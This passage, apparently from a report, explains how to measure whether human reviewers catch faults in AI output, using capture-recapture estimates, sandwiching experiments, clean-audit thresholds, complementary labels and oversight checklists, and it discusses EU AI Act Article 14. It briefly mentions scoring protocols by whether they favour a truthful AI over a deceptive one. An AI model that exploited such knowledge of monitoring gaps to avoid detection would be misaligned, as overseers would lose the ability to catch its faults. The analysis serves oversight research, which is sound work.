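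Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first reviewer found 30 faults and the second found 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's 30. The second reviewer caught 60% of the first's faults and so seems to catch 60% of all faults. If 24 is 60% of the total, the total should be 40. Together the reviewers found 36 different faults, so both missed about four.

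This works only if the faults one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose an output contains 50 obvious faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. Each reviewer finds about 50 faults, and 41 are on both lists, so together they find 59. The formula estimates a total of 61, which suggests they missed two faults when they actually missed 41.

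Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that an AI makes a fault and a checker misses it, based on work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985 on separately written programs that fail together. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers:

share of faults both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance.

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. When the same faults tend to be hard for both reviewers, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. When the reviewers have opposite strengths, the covariance can be negative and the estimate too high. Most pairs of reviewers probably find some of the same faults hard, so a low estimate is weak evidence that few faults remain, but a high estimate is a good reason to check the work again.

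### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests a whole protocol, including any AI assistance. The name refers to the model's ability on the chosen task, which lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the result. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, non-experts use the protocol to supervise a model on a task they could not do or check alone, and experts then evaluate the result without doing the task themselves. The smaller the gap between the results that non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors, the better the protocol.

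Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this method in 2022, and found that people who talked to a model did better than the model alone or people working without it. Their questions already had known answers, so they used an answer key instead of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the method to people who want a model to write software but can't fully specify what they want or check the result.

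One way to score a protocol is by the share of the gap it closes:

(accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy).

If non-experts score 55% alone and 70% with the protocol, and experts score 90%, the protocol closes 43% of the gap with experts. But if the model alone scores 75%, the non-experts would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Recchia and colleagues' participants also did worse than the model they talked to, and the researchers call for more rigorous baselines in such experiments.

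Accuracy also doesn't show what an AI would learn from training on the verdicts. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) instead score an oversight protocol by how much it favours an AI that tells the truth over one that deceives. They argue that earlier experiments, mostly on debate, used methods that don't carry over to other protocols.

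The main weakness of sandwiching is that it needs experts who can recognise the right answer. A protocol that helps students supervise a model on questions that lawyers can answer may not help lawyers supervise a model that knows more law than they do.

### Clean audits and the case for skipping review

Lijo also works out how much evidence would justify not reviewing outputs at all. In the earlier example, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of outputs are faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the organisation needs about 3/0.0085 audits in a row without a fault, or 352 by the exact formula. The number rises quickly with the harm that a missed fault does:

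| Later work caused by a missed fault | Fault rate below which review doesn't pay | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | about 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | about 36,000 |

These numbers hold only if auditors catch every fault. If they catch 80%, the first row rises to 440. A plan that allowed for one fault among the audits would need about 560. The audits cover only one kind of task, and a new model would need its own audits.

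In Lijo's experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error was counted as a loss of 600 minutes, so review was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. All 140 audited briefs were clean, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 2.1%, and Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. However, the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so they count as fewer than 140 independent audits. If they count as only 20, the conclusion no longer follows, because the upper limit rises to 14%, well above 4.5%.

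### When nobody has the answers

For fuzzy tasks for which experts can't supply an answer key, Bowkis and colleagues propose testing review on finished research that the model hasn't seen. Non-experts would work on it with AI agents, and researchers would vary the team structure and review method to see which most often led to the right conclusion. Another test would give an agent the notes and code from part of a finished project and compare how well the agent and people continue the work. More finished research is new to older, weaker models because their training data ends earlier.

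The people in such a test must not know the results either, and the agents must not be able to look them up. The published conclusion may also be wrong. A more basic limitation is that finished projects may be easier to judge than open questions, because somebody managed to finish them.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that no single expert can judge. Experts provide "complementary labels", which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what disease the patient does have. Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong AI answer then has a one in three chance of being ruled out, so if experts rule out 5% of the AI's answers, about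 15% must be wrong.

An organisation could apply this to approved outputs to estimate how many faults reviewers missed. It would need more than three times as many of these labels as full answers to get the same precision. The simple calculation fails if experts rule out the more obviously wrong answers first.

### Lists of conditions for effective oversight

Where an organisation can't measure detection directly, it can at least check whether its reviewers have what they need. Ghanem lists seven conditions, each with an indicator:

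| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task unaided and keep practising it | Share of planted faults they catch without AI help |
| Time | Reviewers have longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Reviewers can see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the AI is | Missing fields in decision records |
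| Judgement before verdict | Reviewers record a view before they see the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Reviewers regularly meet faults, including planted ones | Share of planted faults caught over time; overrides against the AI's error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reviewers don't belong to the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
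| Authority to halt | Someone can stop the system before it does harm | Time taken to stop it in drills |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a shorter list of requirements: the overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails; at the next, they catch its errors; and at the highest, people and AI do better together than either would alone. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do it.

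All three lists include information and the power to intervene. Ghanem's is the easiest to audit, but it leaves out reviewers' intentions and incentives. Only its indicators for competence and vigilance measure detection. A reviewer can keep a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. Ghanem reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether organisations that do well on all seven conditions catch more faults. Reduced harm is a better measure in principle, but an organisation trying to prevent a rare disaster can't wait to see how often it happens.

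### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

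- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't set a minimum error-detection rate for overseers or require anyone to test them.

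These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

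Critics doubt that such duties will make AI safer. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise the use of faulty algorithms. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes a similar argument using an imaginary hospital where doctors approve an AI's treatment plans. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor signed them, even if the doctor can't explain them or has no authority to change them. The article calls the Act's approach "empirically naïve", but says oversight can have other benefits, such as giving patients someone who can explain or reconsider a decision.

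In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much responsibility for over-reliance on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. They also expect the duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance to be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since the raters Jain and colleagues studied over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings.

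The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators some basis for requesting evidence, and the unfinished standards could specify what kind. Green proposes a stricter rule, under which a government agency would have to show that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm.
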